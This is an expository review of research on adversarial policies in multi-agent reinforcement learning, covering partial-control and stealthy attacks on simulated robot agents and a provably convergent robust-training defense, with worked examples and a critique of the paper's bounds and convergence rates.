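# Adversarial policies under partial control and a provably convergent defense in reinforcement learning (Liu et al. 2024)

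## Background: attacking an agent through its opponent

An adversarial policy attacks a trained computer agent through the behavior of another agent in the same environment. The attacker takes over an opponent, a teammate or a bystander and makes it act so that the victim, responding as it learned to, does badly. The attacker does not alter the victim's code or sensors. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues set out to extend the usual model of this attack to cover an attacker who controls the other agent only part of the time. They also sought a defense that trains the victim in a way that provably leads to the most robust policy it can have.

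### Policies, values and Markov games

The victims in this literature are agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes those probabilities. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The agent's value is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

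A Markov game extends this to several agents who act at the same time. For two agents, the victim ν and the other agent α, the definition needs a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, a distribution over starting states and the discount factor. It also needs a transition rule, which gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and the two actions. Earlier history plays no part. The victim's value now depends on both policies:

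$$V(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_\nu(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step t, $a_t$ is the pair of actions and $r_\nu$ is the victim's reward.

In a small example, a runner (ν) faces two gates and a guard (α) can cover one of them per step. If the runner tries the uncovered gate, it gets through, collects a reward of 1, and the game ends. Otherwise both choose again. If p is the runner's chance of getting through on each step, its value satisfies V = p + (1 − p)γV, so V = p / (1 − (1 − p)γ). Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the runner tries the left gate 80% of the time. Against a guard who picks gates at random, this bias does not lower the runner's value, since p is 0.5 and the value is about 0.91 either way. A guard who follows an adversarial policy of always covering the left gate cuts p to 0.2 and the value to about 0.71. A runner who chose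 evenly between the gates would get 0.91 against any guard.

How the runner acquires such a habit depends on the opponents it trains against. Developers of game-playing agents commonly use self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, or two agents train against each other's earlier versions. They hope both sides end up near a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In a purely competitive game, no opponent can exploit a victim that plays its equilibrium policy. But self-play does not always get close to an equilibrium, and if the runner's opponents never specialized in the left gate, training gave it no incentive to drop the habit.

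### From altered inputs to hostile behavior

Earlier attacks altered the victim's inputs. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied a technique used against image classifiers, where a slight change to a picture can produce a wrong label. They perturbed the images seen by agents playing four Atari games and trained with three different algorithms. Perturbations designed for one policy also interfered with other policies for the same task, so an attacker did not always need the victim's own network. Other researchers altered the victim's actions before they reached the environment, or changed the transition rule itself.

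All of this requires access that an attacker may not have. Liu and colleagues observe that falsifying an air traffic control radar would require tampering with the sensor or breaking into the communication system, whereas flying a commercial drone to interfere with the radar requires neither. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) make the same point about driving and trading in *Adversarial Policies*. Another driver can change what a self-driving car's camera records only by driving, and cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. A trader can place orders that appear in the market data a trading agent reads, but cannot change other traders' orders.

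Their attacker therefore controls only the opponent. The attacker can play against the victim as often as it likes, but has no access to the weights of the victim's network. The victim's policy stays fixed, which is realistic enough, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. This also makes the attacker's job much easier, because a fixed victim is part of the environment and the two-agent game becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

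### The first adversarial policies

Gleave and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots that Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues had trained by self-play in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). In normal play, the blocker in a running game raises its hand to obstruct the runner, which has learned to duck. In a penalty shootout, the kicker lifts the ball high, and the defender uses its hands and legs to stop it.

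Training the victims had taken between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Each attacker got 20 million, under 3% of that, or roughly eight hours on four processor cores. The attackers learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and received a reward only at the end of each episode: positive for a win, negative for a loss or a tie. In their slides Gleave and colleagues compare win rates for three games between humanoid robots:

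| Game | The victim's task | Normal opponent wins | Adversarial policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Run past a blocker to a finish line | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | Score past a goalkeeper | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | Stay standing after the other wrestler falls | 71% | 63% |

The attackers won without playing well in any ordinary sense. In the first two games, they lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the victim fell over or kicked badly without being touched. In sumo, a wrestler who falls loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of cases. Against two other victims, the attacker won less often than a normal opponent did.

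Gleave and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently strange opponent would have the same effect, using one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. Both won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, but 30% to 50% of the time in Kick and Defend. So in most of these games strange behavior alone was not enough, and the attacker's postures worked because it had been trained against that victim.

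In a second check, the researchers "masked" the victim by replacing its view of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. In You Shall Not Pass, the masked runner did worse against a normal blocker, which won 78% of the time. But against the adversarial policy, the masked runner won 99% of its games, while the unmasked runner had lost 86%. The attack therefore works through what the victim sees. It was also less effective when the victim observed less of its opponent. In a sumo game between four-legged "Ant" robots, the attacker's joint positions filled 15 dimensions of the victim's observation instead of 24, and the attacker's win rate was much lower.

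The results for the two runners and two blockers are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker beats the sighted runner, the masked runner beats the attacker, and the normal blocker beats the masked runner while only about breaking even with the sighted one. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) suggests that this circularity explains why self-play left the victims exposed, since self-play assumes that policies can be ranked from weaker to stronger.

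The 86% comes from the best of five training runs. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the attack in the same game with eight random starting points and got an average just above 50%, barely better than a normal blocker. One successful attacker is still enough to show that the victim has a weakness, but anyone mounting the attack should expect to train several attackers and keep the best.

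Wu and colleagues also made the attack more reliable by adding a term to the attacker's objective that rewards changing the victim's actions. The term has the most weight when the victim's network is relying on its observations of the attacker. The average win rate rose to about 60% in You Shall Not Pass, and from 90% to 100% in simulated Pong.

In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) dealt with games in which one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss. Their attacker maximizes its own value minus the victim's. In the strategy game StarCraft II, where players earn many intermediate rewards that have little to do with hurting the opponent, this attacker won 98% of games, compared with 31% for the earlier method.

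### Retraining against a known attacker

The obvious remedy is to train the victim against the attacker that beat it. Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass, and the attacker's win rate dropped from 87% to around 10%. But a victim trained only against the attacker forgot how to play against a normal blocker. Training against an equal mix of both opponents largely fixed this, although the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%.

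When the researchers repeated the attack against the retrained victim, a new attacker won 88% of games, according to the slides. It also won 76% against the original victim. The first attacker had won without contact, but this one lay on the ground and tripped the runner. Gleave takes this as a sign that retraining did make the victim meaningfully more robust, since confusion no longer worked and the attacker had to resort to physical interference. That seems a fair description of the behavior, but the attacker's win rate was no lower than before.

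Guo and colleagues found the same weakness using two attack methods, an older one and their own. A StarCraft II agent trained against the older attack won or tied 87% of games against that attack but only 4% against theirs. The gap was much smaller in You Shall Not Pass, where the figures were 91% and 86%. In StarCraft II, training against their stronger attack also protected against the older one.

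More rounds of retraining do not reliably solve the problem either. The web page *Iterated adversarial training* describes a later experiment on the board game Go, in which researchers alternately trained a victim and an attacker for nine rounds. A newly trained attacker then beat the final victim in 81% of games when the victim searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096.

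Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, since a victim that trains against one attacker learns to beat that attacker. The victim needs to do well against the worst attacker it could meet, and retraining against any particular attacker does not optimize for that.

### Why attacker and victim play a zero-sum game

A game is zero-sum if one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. The robot games are roughly zero-sum, but the attack does not require the agents to be competitors. For example, someone could hijack one of two robots built to carry a table together, without caring about the table. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the attacker only wants to minimize the victim's value V, while the victim wants to maximize it. Their payoffs are −V and V, which sum to zero whatever reward the designers originally gave to agent α. α's original purpose remains only in its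 benign policy, the one it would follow if nobody attacked.

This assumption differs from the one Guo and colleagues dropped. The first attackers maximized α's own reward, which hurts the victim only to the extent that the game is zero-sum. Liu and colleagues put the harm to the victim directly into the attacker's objective. A real attacker may well have other goals too, but no attacker with the same degree of control can push V lower than one whose only goal is to minimize it. A guarantee against that attacker therefore also holds against the others, though it is somewhat pessimistic.

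Gleave and colleagues studied only competitive games because in tasks that depend on cooperation, such as driving, even the optimal policy may be exploitable. For example, an agent carrying a table with a partner may drop it if the partner turns hostile, even if the agent's policy is the best possible. The most robust policy is the one with the highest worst-case value, but that value can still be low.

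### Two gaps in the earlier work

Liu and colleagues identify two shortcomings in earlier attacks. The attacker had full control of the other agent at every time step, while a real hijacker may meet resistance and succeed only some of the time. Full control also tends to produce conspicuous behavior, such as a blocker lying contorted on the floor, which reveals the attack in a single still image. They address these shortcomings with an attack budget, which sets how often the attacker gets to choose α's action.

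The other shortcoming is the lack of efficient defenses with proofs. Liu and colleagues' claim to be first needs some care, because Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, also present their method as the first provable defense against adversarial policies. Guo, Wu and colleagues prove that their training method converges to a Nash equilibrium as training continues indefinitely, but this asymptotic result does not by itself bound how long training takes. Liu and colleagues claim such a bound for their method, in which the number of training steps grows only polynomially as the required accuracy becomes stricter.

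## Partial control and stealth

### A mixture of two policies

Liu and colleagues express partial control as a probability. At each time step, the attacker chooses agent α's action with probability ε, the attack budget, and otherwise the benign policy chooses it. In every state s, agent α therefore follows the mixture

$$\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)=(1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)+\epsilon\,\tilde\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)$$

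where $\hat\pi_\alpha$ is the benign policy and $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ the adversarial one. The attacker looks for the adversarial policy that makes the victim's value as low as possible, given that the benign policy will keep interrupting. With ε = 0 there is no attack, and with ε = 1 the attacker has the full control that earlier researchers assumed.

In the runner and guard game, suppose the benign guard picks gates at random and the attacker always covers the left one. With ε = 0.3, the guard covers the left gate 65% of the time. The runner that favors this gate gets through on 41% of steps instead of 50%, and its value falls from 0.91 to 0.87, compared with 0.71 under full control.

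A larger budget ε never makes the attacker worse off, because an attacker with a budget of 0.7 can imitate one with a budget of 0.3 by following the benign policy on some of its own turns. The victim's worst-case value therefore never rises as ε grows.

The same formula appears in earlier work on single agents. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, studied an agent that, with a fixed probability, takes an adversary's action instead of the one it chose. Liu and colleagues call their model a generalization of this one to several agents. In their model, the victim keeps control of all its own actions, and the adversary affects it only through agent α.

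The change of roles matters for the defense because, at ε = 1, a victim facing a fully hijacked opponent can still respond, whereas the agent in the earlier model has no influence on what happens and no training can help it. Tessler and colleagues also prove that their agent always has a deterministic optimal policy. This result does not carry over to the newer model, where the runner does best by choosing between the gates at random. Their training method solves a single-agent problem at each stage, which is possible because of the special structure of their model. At ε = 1 the newer problem is an ordinary Markov game, and the same kind of method would have to solve a problem with two opposed players at each stage.

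### How well the model fits a hijack

Suppose someone hijacks a drone that shares airspace with the victim, and the attack budget is 0.3. The model draws a new controller at every step, regardless of who had control before. The attacker therefore keeps control for an average of 1.4 steps at a time, and its chance of controlling ten given steps in a row is about 6 in a million. The benign policy soon interrupts anything the attacker starts. A real hijacker who broke into the drone's control link would more likely keep control until the operator noticed and took it back.

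This difference can affect the victim's value even when the attacker's average share of control is the same. If a hijacker takes over the guard in 30% of games and keeps control throughout, the biased runner's value averages 0.85, compared with 0.87 when the attacker has a 30% chance of control at each step. A guarantee computed for ε = 0.3 does not cover a hijack that happens 30% of the time and then persists. A guarantee for ε = 1 does, because an attacker who can choose every action can do at least as much harm as one who controls only some of them, whatever the pattern. But the victim then has to prepare for a stronger attacker than it may ever meet.

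The model better suits some other attacks, such as forged radio commands that compete with the operator's, where each command has some chance of getting through. Tessler and colleagues compare their version to abrupt disturbances such as a sudden push. For a constant force, such as the extra weight of a heavier robot, they use a separate model in which the adversary adds a limited perturbation to every action. A persistent hijack also lasts from one step to the next, but it replaces α's actions altogether rather than adding to them.

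An attacker with full control may also choose to use only part of it. Redrawing control at every step is then the attacker's strategy, so the objection about persistence no longer applies. The attacker needs a copy of the benign policy, which may well still be on board. Liu and colleagues use this case to turn a model of resistance into a model of stealth, in which the attacker deliberately lowers ε and accepts a weaker attack in return for more normal behavior.

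### Three bounds on what the attacker can change

Three propositions bound the change that a given budget allows. They use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two policies assign to each action. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In any state, the mixture is at most ε away from the benign policy.

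The propositions hold for every policy within that distance, a slightly wider class than the mixtures. A mixture gives each action at least 1 − ε times its probability under the benign policy, whereas a policy within distance ε may drop a rare action entirely. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023), which uses the single-agent version of the model, also notes that the two classes are closely related.

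In a single step, the victim sees a state, takes an action and then sees the next state, whose probabilities depend partly on α's action. The attack changes those probabilities by at most ε in total variation distance, because α's policy affects the next state only through α's action. By the data processing inequality, passing two distributions through the same random process cannot make them easier to tell apart.

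The next bound is on the state distribution, which discounts later visits just as the value discounts later rewards. The absolute differences between the attacked and unattacked distributions, summed over all states, are at most 2γε/(1 − γ). Each step can add a difference of up to 2ε, measured by the same sum, and later steps may carry it forward without shrinking it. Discounting limits the total because only roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps count.

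If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the victim's value changes by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². The proof bounds two effects of α's different actions. They can change the reward in a given state, which contributes up to 2ε per step on average, and they can lead to different states, which contributes up to 2γε/(1 − γ). These add up to 2ε/(1 − γ), and summing over the discounted steps multiplies this by another 1/(1 − γ).

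### The bounds with numbers

This kind of training commonly uses a discount factor of 0.99. The victim's value then lies between 0 and 100, so a bound above 100 is uninformative. The summed difference between two state distributions cannot exceed 2.

| What changes | Bound | Largest possible change at γ = 0.99 | Bound at ε = 0.3 | Informative when ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's value | 2ε/(1 − γ)² | 100 | 6,000 | 0.005 |
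| State distribution | 2γε/(1 − γ) | 2 | 59.4 | about 0.01 |
| Next state, one step | ε | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

The experiments use budgets of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, far above the range in which the first two bounds are informative. The appendix lists several training settings for the Robosumo robots but not γ. Its value would hardly matter, because at ε = 0.3 the value bound is informative only if γ is below 0.4, and an agent with such a low γ would ignore nearly everything beyond the next few steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the value bound is a worst case and may be unsuitable for certifying robustness when γ is close to 1.

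A tighter proof would not rescue the bounds. Imagine running the attacked and unattacked games side by side with the same random draws. They are identical until the attacker's first action, and only then can they diverge. This argument limits the loss of value to

$$\frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\epsilon)}$$

which is 97.7 out of 100 at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.3. Some games reach this limit. For example, the victim might earn 1 per step until the attacker's first action, which ends its earnings for good. In such a game, an attacker who acts on one step in a hundred cuts the victim's value by half.

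This weakens one of Liu and colleagues' conclusions. They say that their attacker needs a sufficient budget to do much damage, whereas a tiny change to a picture is enough to fool an image classifier. That is true for very small budgets, but in a long game a budget of 0.01 can already be sufficient. How much damage a budget of 0.3 does depends on the game, so only experiments can measure it.

The one-step bound remains informative at these budgets. If an attack is as likely as not beforehand, a total variation distance of 0.3 means that an observer who sees one transition can correctly guess whether an attack is under way at most 65% of the time. But the observer can keep watching. At ε = 0.3, the probability that the attacker has acted at least once in ten steps is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. If the attacker's actions are recognizable, an observer who sees all ten steps can be right almost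 99% of the time. If they are not, the attack stays hidden for longer, but the budget alone does not ensure this.

### The Robosumo experiment

Theory establishes little about stealth at these budgets, so the case for it rests mostly on an experiment. Gleave and colleagues' contorted attackers looked wrong even in still images, so Liu and colleagues measure stealth by the state distribution. If the attacked game passes through much the same states as the normal game, its images should look much the same too.

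The researchers tested this in Robosumo, a simulated wrestling game in which a legged robot tries to force its opponent out of the ring. Matches were between two ants, two bugs or two spiders. The researchers trained attackers with budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1 and compared ones that all won about 60% of their matches. Otherwise, the weaker attackers might have looked more normal simply because they won less often.

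The researchers then used three distance measures to compare the states in attacked and unattacked matches. They included only the part of the state that the victim observes and left out features that varied little. Wasserstein-2 distance reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and Hellinger distance reflects how little the distributions overlap. On all three measures, attackers with partial control changed the state distribution less than attackers with full control. A separate comparison between budgets of 0.2 and 1, again at equal win rates, gave the same result.

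Videos of the matches also suggest that partial control is stealthier. The full-control attacker flips the victim onto its back and later ends up on its own back, while the behavior at ε = 0.3 looks closer to that of a normal match.

The appendix's lists of the ten most variable features provide a rough check, with less clear-cut results. For the bugs, eight of the ten features from normal matches remain on the list under a partial-control attack, compared with five under full control. For the ants, nine remain under either attack, and for the spiders, six. This does not contradict the distance measurements, since a ranking can stay the same while the values behind it shift, but it suggests that the difference between the attacks may be easier to see in some robots than in others.

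The matching is hard to interpret. A full-control attacker scores 0.90 against an undefended ant elsewhere in the paper, so the researchers must have used a weaker one to get a win rate of 0.6, but the paper does not explain how they obtained it. If they stopped its training early, it might have thrashed about more than a fully trained attacker, which would exaggerate the benefit of partial control, or strayed less from normal behavior, which would understate the benefit. An attack with a win rate of 0.6 is also fairly mild, since two equally good robots would each score 0.5.

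Liu and colleagues also did not test whether human observers or an automatic detector could pick out the attacked matches. The distances show that partial control is less conspicuous than full control, but a smaller shift may still be large enough to notice. Leaving out features that vary little may also hide some of the evidence, because a change in a feature that hardly moves in normal play can be the clearest sign of an attack.

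### Other definitions of stealth

A state distribution records how often each state occurs but not in what order. Suppose a robot normally paces from side to side, but under attack it stands on the left for the first half of the match and on the right for the second. Both positions are as common as before, so still images would not reveal the attack, but anyone watching the video would notice. Two earlier papers define stealth in ways that account for the order of states, although both deal with attacks on the victim's own inputs or actions.

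Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, consider an attacker who intercepts the victim's action and substitutes another. They argue that limiting the size of an attack does not make it stealthy, because detection depends on the victim's detection method and on how the system normally behaves over time. The victim does not know when an attack will begin and wants to detect it quickly without too many false alarms. Russo and Proutiere therefore define stealth by the information rate, the average evidence of an attack per step, measured by the KL divergence of the attacked transitions from the normal ones.

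When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable detection delay is roughly the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the information rate. If the victim accepts one false alarm in a million steps, a rate of 0.1 gives a delay of about 140 steps and a rate of 0.01 gives about 1,400. A known detection rule comes close to this minimum by adding up the evidence and raising an alarm when the total passes a threshold. On this definition, an attack that continues forever will eventually be detected unless its rate is zero, and stealth means delaying detection.

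*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who falsifies what the victim sees but must keep the KL divergence between normal and attacked histories of observations and actions below a threshold. If the divergence is zero, no test can do better than guessing at detecting the attack. In the paper's smallest example, the game starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The attacker always misreports the first state and misreports the second half the time, so the victim sees each state as often as it would without the attack. The victim's expected reward still falls from 1 to 1/6. An attacker who does not care about detection can reduce it to 0.

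Franzmeyer and colleagues also measured detection directly, a test that is missing for Robosumo. They attacked agents in four simulated control tasks and gave the victims an automatic detector, tuned to raise a false alarm 3% of the time. It caught earlier attacks almost every time but rarely caught the new ones. Ten human participants also watched videos of two of the tasks. They easily spotted the earlier attacks but rated the new ones as suspicious about as often as they did unattacked runs. With only ten people and two simple tasks, this is not much evidence about human observers in general.

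Liu and colleagues argue that their one-step bound also ensures low detectability in the sense of these two papers, but this claim is stronger than the bound supports. The budget limits total variation distance, whereas the KL divergence that Russo and Proutiere use can be infinite at any positive ε. It is infinite if the attacker makes a move that leads to a state impossible in normal play, because observing that state once proves that something is wrong. The mixture permits such moves, which Russo and Proutiere exclude by assumption.

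Franzmeyer and colleagues measure the divergence in the other direction, where the budget does limit it. Any normal step remains at least 1 − ε times as likely under attack, so the divergence over T steps is at most −T ln(1 − ε). At ε = 0.3, this limit is about 36 over 100 steps, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. To guarantee a total below 0.1 over the same 100 steps, the attacker would need a budget of about 0.001.

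Another approach is to include stealth in the attacker's planning problem. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* for attackers who manipulate states, observations, actions or rewards. They show that these attackers can compute an optimal stealthy attack in polynomial time, but that finding the best defense is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method that works in every case is unlikely to exist.

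Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, also studied attacks through another agent. In the final stage of training, their attacker is rewarded for causing large changes in the victim's actions and penalized for causing large changes in what the victim observes. This discourages conspicuous behavior directly, without limiting how often the attacker acts. The attack success rate also rose during this stage in all six environments, for example from 80% to 85% in You Shall Not Pass. Making an attack less intrusive may therefore not always weaken it, although the extra training could account for some of the gain. Jiang and colleagues measured only how often the attacks succeeded, so it is unclear whether a detector would have missed them.

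## The most robust victim and the proof that training reaches it

Because retraining against one attacker leaves the victim open to others, Liu and colleagues measure robustness against the worst attacker that the budget ε allows. They define the exploitability of a victim's policy as

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_\nu)=-\min_{\tilde\pi_\alpha}V\big(\pi_\nu,\,(1-\epsilon)\hat\pi_\alpha+\epsilon\tilde\pi_\alpha\big)$$

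The minimum is the victim's worst-case value, so the most robust policy is the one with the lowest exploitability. In the runner and guard game under full control, a runner that tries the left gate 80% of the time has an exploitability of −0.71. A runner that chooses evenly between the gates has an exploitability of −0.91, the lowest possible.

### Why a Nash equilibrium is more than the victim needs

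In a Nash equilibrium between victim and attacker, the victim's policy is always a most robust one, meaning that no other policy has a higher worst-case value. The attacker cannot lower the victim's value by changing its own policy, so the equilibrium value is the victim's worst case. Any other victim policy would earn no more than this against the equilibrium attacker, so its worst case cannot be higher.

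A most robust victim and an attacker playing a best response to it do not always form an equilibrium. Suppose the runner chooses evenly between the gates and the guard always covers the left one. The runner's policy is the most robust one, and the guard is playing a best response, because every guard does equally well against an even runner. But the runner could raise its value from 0.91 to 1 by always going right, so the pair is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium also requires an attacker that the victim cannot exploit, which a developer defending the runner does not need.

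Liu and colleagues therefore minimize exploitability directly. They point out that even a local equilibrium is computationally hard to find when the two players' objective has no special structure, so a general-purpose solver would not be guaranteed to run quickly. Their proof has to use the structure of Markov games.

### Why learning at equal speed goes in circles

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Rock-Paper-Scissors, which is their defense problem with a single state and ε = 1. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The most robust policy plays each action a third of the time and has an exploitability of 0.

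Suppose the victim starts by playing rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, while the attacker plays each action with equal probability. At each step, both players add 0.1 times each action's expected payoff to that action's probability.

1. Paper earns the attacker 0.1 per game and scissors loses 0.1, so the attacker shifts from scissors to paper. The victim does not move yet, since all its actions earn 0 against an even attacker.
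2. Rock now loses on average, so the victim plays it less. After nine steps the victim is close to even play, but by then the attacker favors paper, rock still loses, and the victim keeps cutting it.
3. After 18 steps, the victim plays rock only 25% of the time. The attacker is roughly back to even play and begins to shift toward scissors, which makes rock profitable again.
4. After 37 steps, the victim is overplaying rock as it did at the start, but now at 45%.

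The victim's exploitability has risen from 0.10 to 0.17. Each player responds to the other's policy from the previous step, so both overshoot. With a step size of η, the sum of the two policies' squared distances from even play grows by a factor of 1 + 3η² per step until some probability reaches zero. A smaller step slows this growth but does not reverse it. Liu and colleagues found that neither taking turns nor letting both players jump to their best responses helped.

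Suppose the attacker plays a best response at every step and the victim uses a step size of 0.01. Against the original victim, the attacker always plays paper, so the victim moves one percentage point from rock to scissors. After four steps, the victim plays 36% rock, 30% paper and 34% scissors, and the attacker's best response switches to rock. The victim then moves a point from scissors to paper. After nine steps, it plays 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors. Its exploitability is now 0.01 and stays near that level. A smaller step size would bring the exploitability closer to zero.

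This works because the best response always targets the victim's greatest current weakness, so each small step repairs that weakness instead of defending against a policy the attacker no longer uses.

Averaging the policies over a whole cycle would also give nearly even play in Rock-Paper-Scissors. But *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) explains that this averaging depends on convexity, which games with several states generally lack.

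### The two algorithms

Algorithm 1 applies the same idea to any finite Markov game:

1. Start with a random victim policy.
2. Compute the attacker's best response to the current victim, given that the benign policy acts with probability 1 − ε. The procedure that does this is the min oracle.
3. Keep the attacker fixed and move the victim's policy a small step in the direction that raises its value fastest. If the result is not a valid set of probabilities, replace it with the nearest valid one.
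4. Go back to line 2, and stop after T rounds.
5. Output one of the victim's policies from the run, chosen at random with weights proportional to the step sizes.

Line 3 computes the gradient with the attacker's best response held fixed, even though the attacker will change its response once the victim's policy changes. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimization, justifies this. Wherever the worst-case value has a gradient, that gradient equals the one computed with the best response fixed.

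Line 2 takes the most computation, since in a large game the attacker must solve a complete reinforcement learning problem before each of the victim's steps. Algorithm 2 replaces the best response with one gradient step for the attacker, computed from the same pair of policies as the victim's step. The attacker's step is far larger than the victim's, a difference called timescale separation. Because the victim barely moves between rounds, the attacker can catch up. It only needs to do nearly as much harm as the best response, without matching the best-response policy itself, which can jump from paper to rock in one round.

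### What the theorem guarantees

For any accuracy δ, Theorem 5.3 states that both algorithms reach

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_\nu^t)\;\le\;\min_{\pi_\nu}\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_\nu)+\delta$$

after a number of rounds T that is polynomial in 1/δ, the numbers of states and actions, 1/(1 − γ) and the mismatch coefficient. For Algorithm 2, the victim's step size is proportional to δ⁸ and the attacker's to δ⁴. At δ = 0.1, constants aside, the attacker's steps are 10,000 times as large.

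The bound applies to the average over the run. No policy can beat the most robust one, so at least half of the policies in the run must be within 2δ of it. The last one may not be among them, so a developer who keeps the final network gets no guarantee from this theorem. Testing every saved policy would find a good one, but each test requires training an attacker.

### The proof, step by step

Liu and colleagues begin the proof by building the benign policy into the rules of a modified game. When the attacker chooses an action in this game, it takes effect with probability ε, and otherwise the benign policy's action does. They average the rewards and transition probabilities accordingly. For example, if a guard picks one of two gates at random when nobody attacks, and the attack budget ε is 0.3, the attacker's action "cover the left gate" means covering it with probability 0.65. Every pair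 of policies has the same value and state distribution as in the original game, but the attacker has full control in the modified one, so existing theory for ordinary zero-sum Markov games applies.

The value is not a concave function of the victim's probabilities, so gradient steps could in principle get stuck at a poor local optimum. A property called gradient domination rules this out. If J is the value in the modified game and C the mismatch coefficient, then

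$$\max_{\pi'_\nu}J(\pi'_\nu,\pi_\alpha)-J(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)\;\le\;\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\bar\pi_\nu}\,\langle\nabla_{\pi_\nu}J(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha),\,\bar\pi_\nu-\pi_\nu\rangle$$

The left side is what the victim could gain by switching to a best response against this attacker. The maximum on the right is the largest gain the gradient predicts for a move toward any other policy. If the gradient predicts no gain, the victim's policy is globally optimal against this attacker. The same holds for the attacker with the signs reversed.

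The mismatch coefficient appears because the gradient for a state is proportional to how often the current policies visit it. A serious mistake in a state they almost never reach therefore hardly affects the gradient, even if a better policy would go there often. The proof limits this problem using the fact that each state's share of visits is at least 1 − γ times its probability as a starting state.

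Gradient domination describes the victim's progress against a fixed attacker, whereas exploitability depends on an attacker that adapts. The worst-case value has kinks wherever the best response switches, as it did from paper to rock, and the slope near a kink can stay steep right up to the optimum. A small slope is therefore an unreliable sign that the victim is close to it. The Moreau envelope rounds off the kinks. If φ is the worst-case value, its envelope is

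$$\phi_\lambda(\pi_\nu)=\max_{\pi'_\nu}\Big[\phi(\pi'_\nu)-\tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\|\pi_\nu-\pi'_\nu\|^2\Big]$$

For example, the envelope of −|x| is a parabola within λ of zero and runs parallel to −|x| elsewhere. The maximum stays at x = 0, but the slope now shrinks to zero as x approaches that point.

Liu and colleagues finish the proof for Algorithm 1 by combining two known results. The first shows that the envelope's squared slope becomes small on average over the run if the best response is exact. The second, from Daskalakis and colleagues, uses the victim's gradient domination to show that a small slope implies near-minimal exploitability.

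Algorithm 2 also needs the attacker to stay close to a best response as the victim changes. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that it does by using a second envelope, for the attacker. While the attacker is far from a best response, each of its steps makes progress, and the victim's much smaller step can undo only a little of it. This part of the argument uses gradient domination for the attacker, which Algorithm 1 does not need because its attacker is already optimal.

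### What was new

Daskalakis and colleagues had already proved that two-timescale learning converges in zero-sum Markov games under full control. Their games end with some positive probability at every step, whereas Liu and colleagues use discounting. This difference is small because a discount factor γ affects the value exactly as a probability 1 − γ of ending after each step would. Since the modified game incorporates partial control, the result for Algorithm 2 is close to a direct application of the earlier theorem.

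Liu and colleagues say their analysis of Algorithm 1 is new even under full control. Daskalakis and colleagues had remarked that their methods could prove that gradient steps against an exact best response succeed, but did not write out the proof. Liu and colleagues' contribution is therefore mainly to recognize that robust training under partial control has this form, and to write out the proof that the earlier paper omitted.

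### Checking the rates

Liu and colleagues give a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ² for Algorithm 1. This depends on how they restate the lemma that links the envelope's slope to exploitability. They bound the excess exploitability by a constant times the squared slope, while the original lemma bounds it by a constant times the slope itself.

The average squared slope after T rounds is at most a constant divided by √T. With the squared version, this bounds the excess directly, so reducing the excess to δ takes about 1/δ² rounds. The original version requires taking a square root first, so the bound is proportional to T^(−1/4) and the number of rounds rises to about 1/δ⁴. Daskalakis and colleagues mention the same δ⁻⁴ rate for a player who faces a best response in every round.

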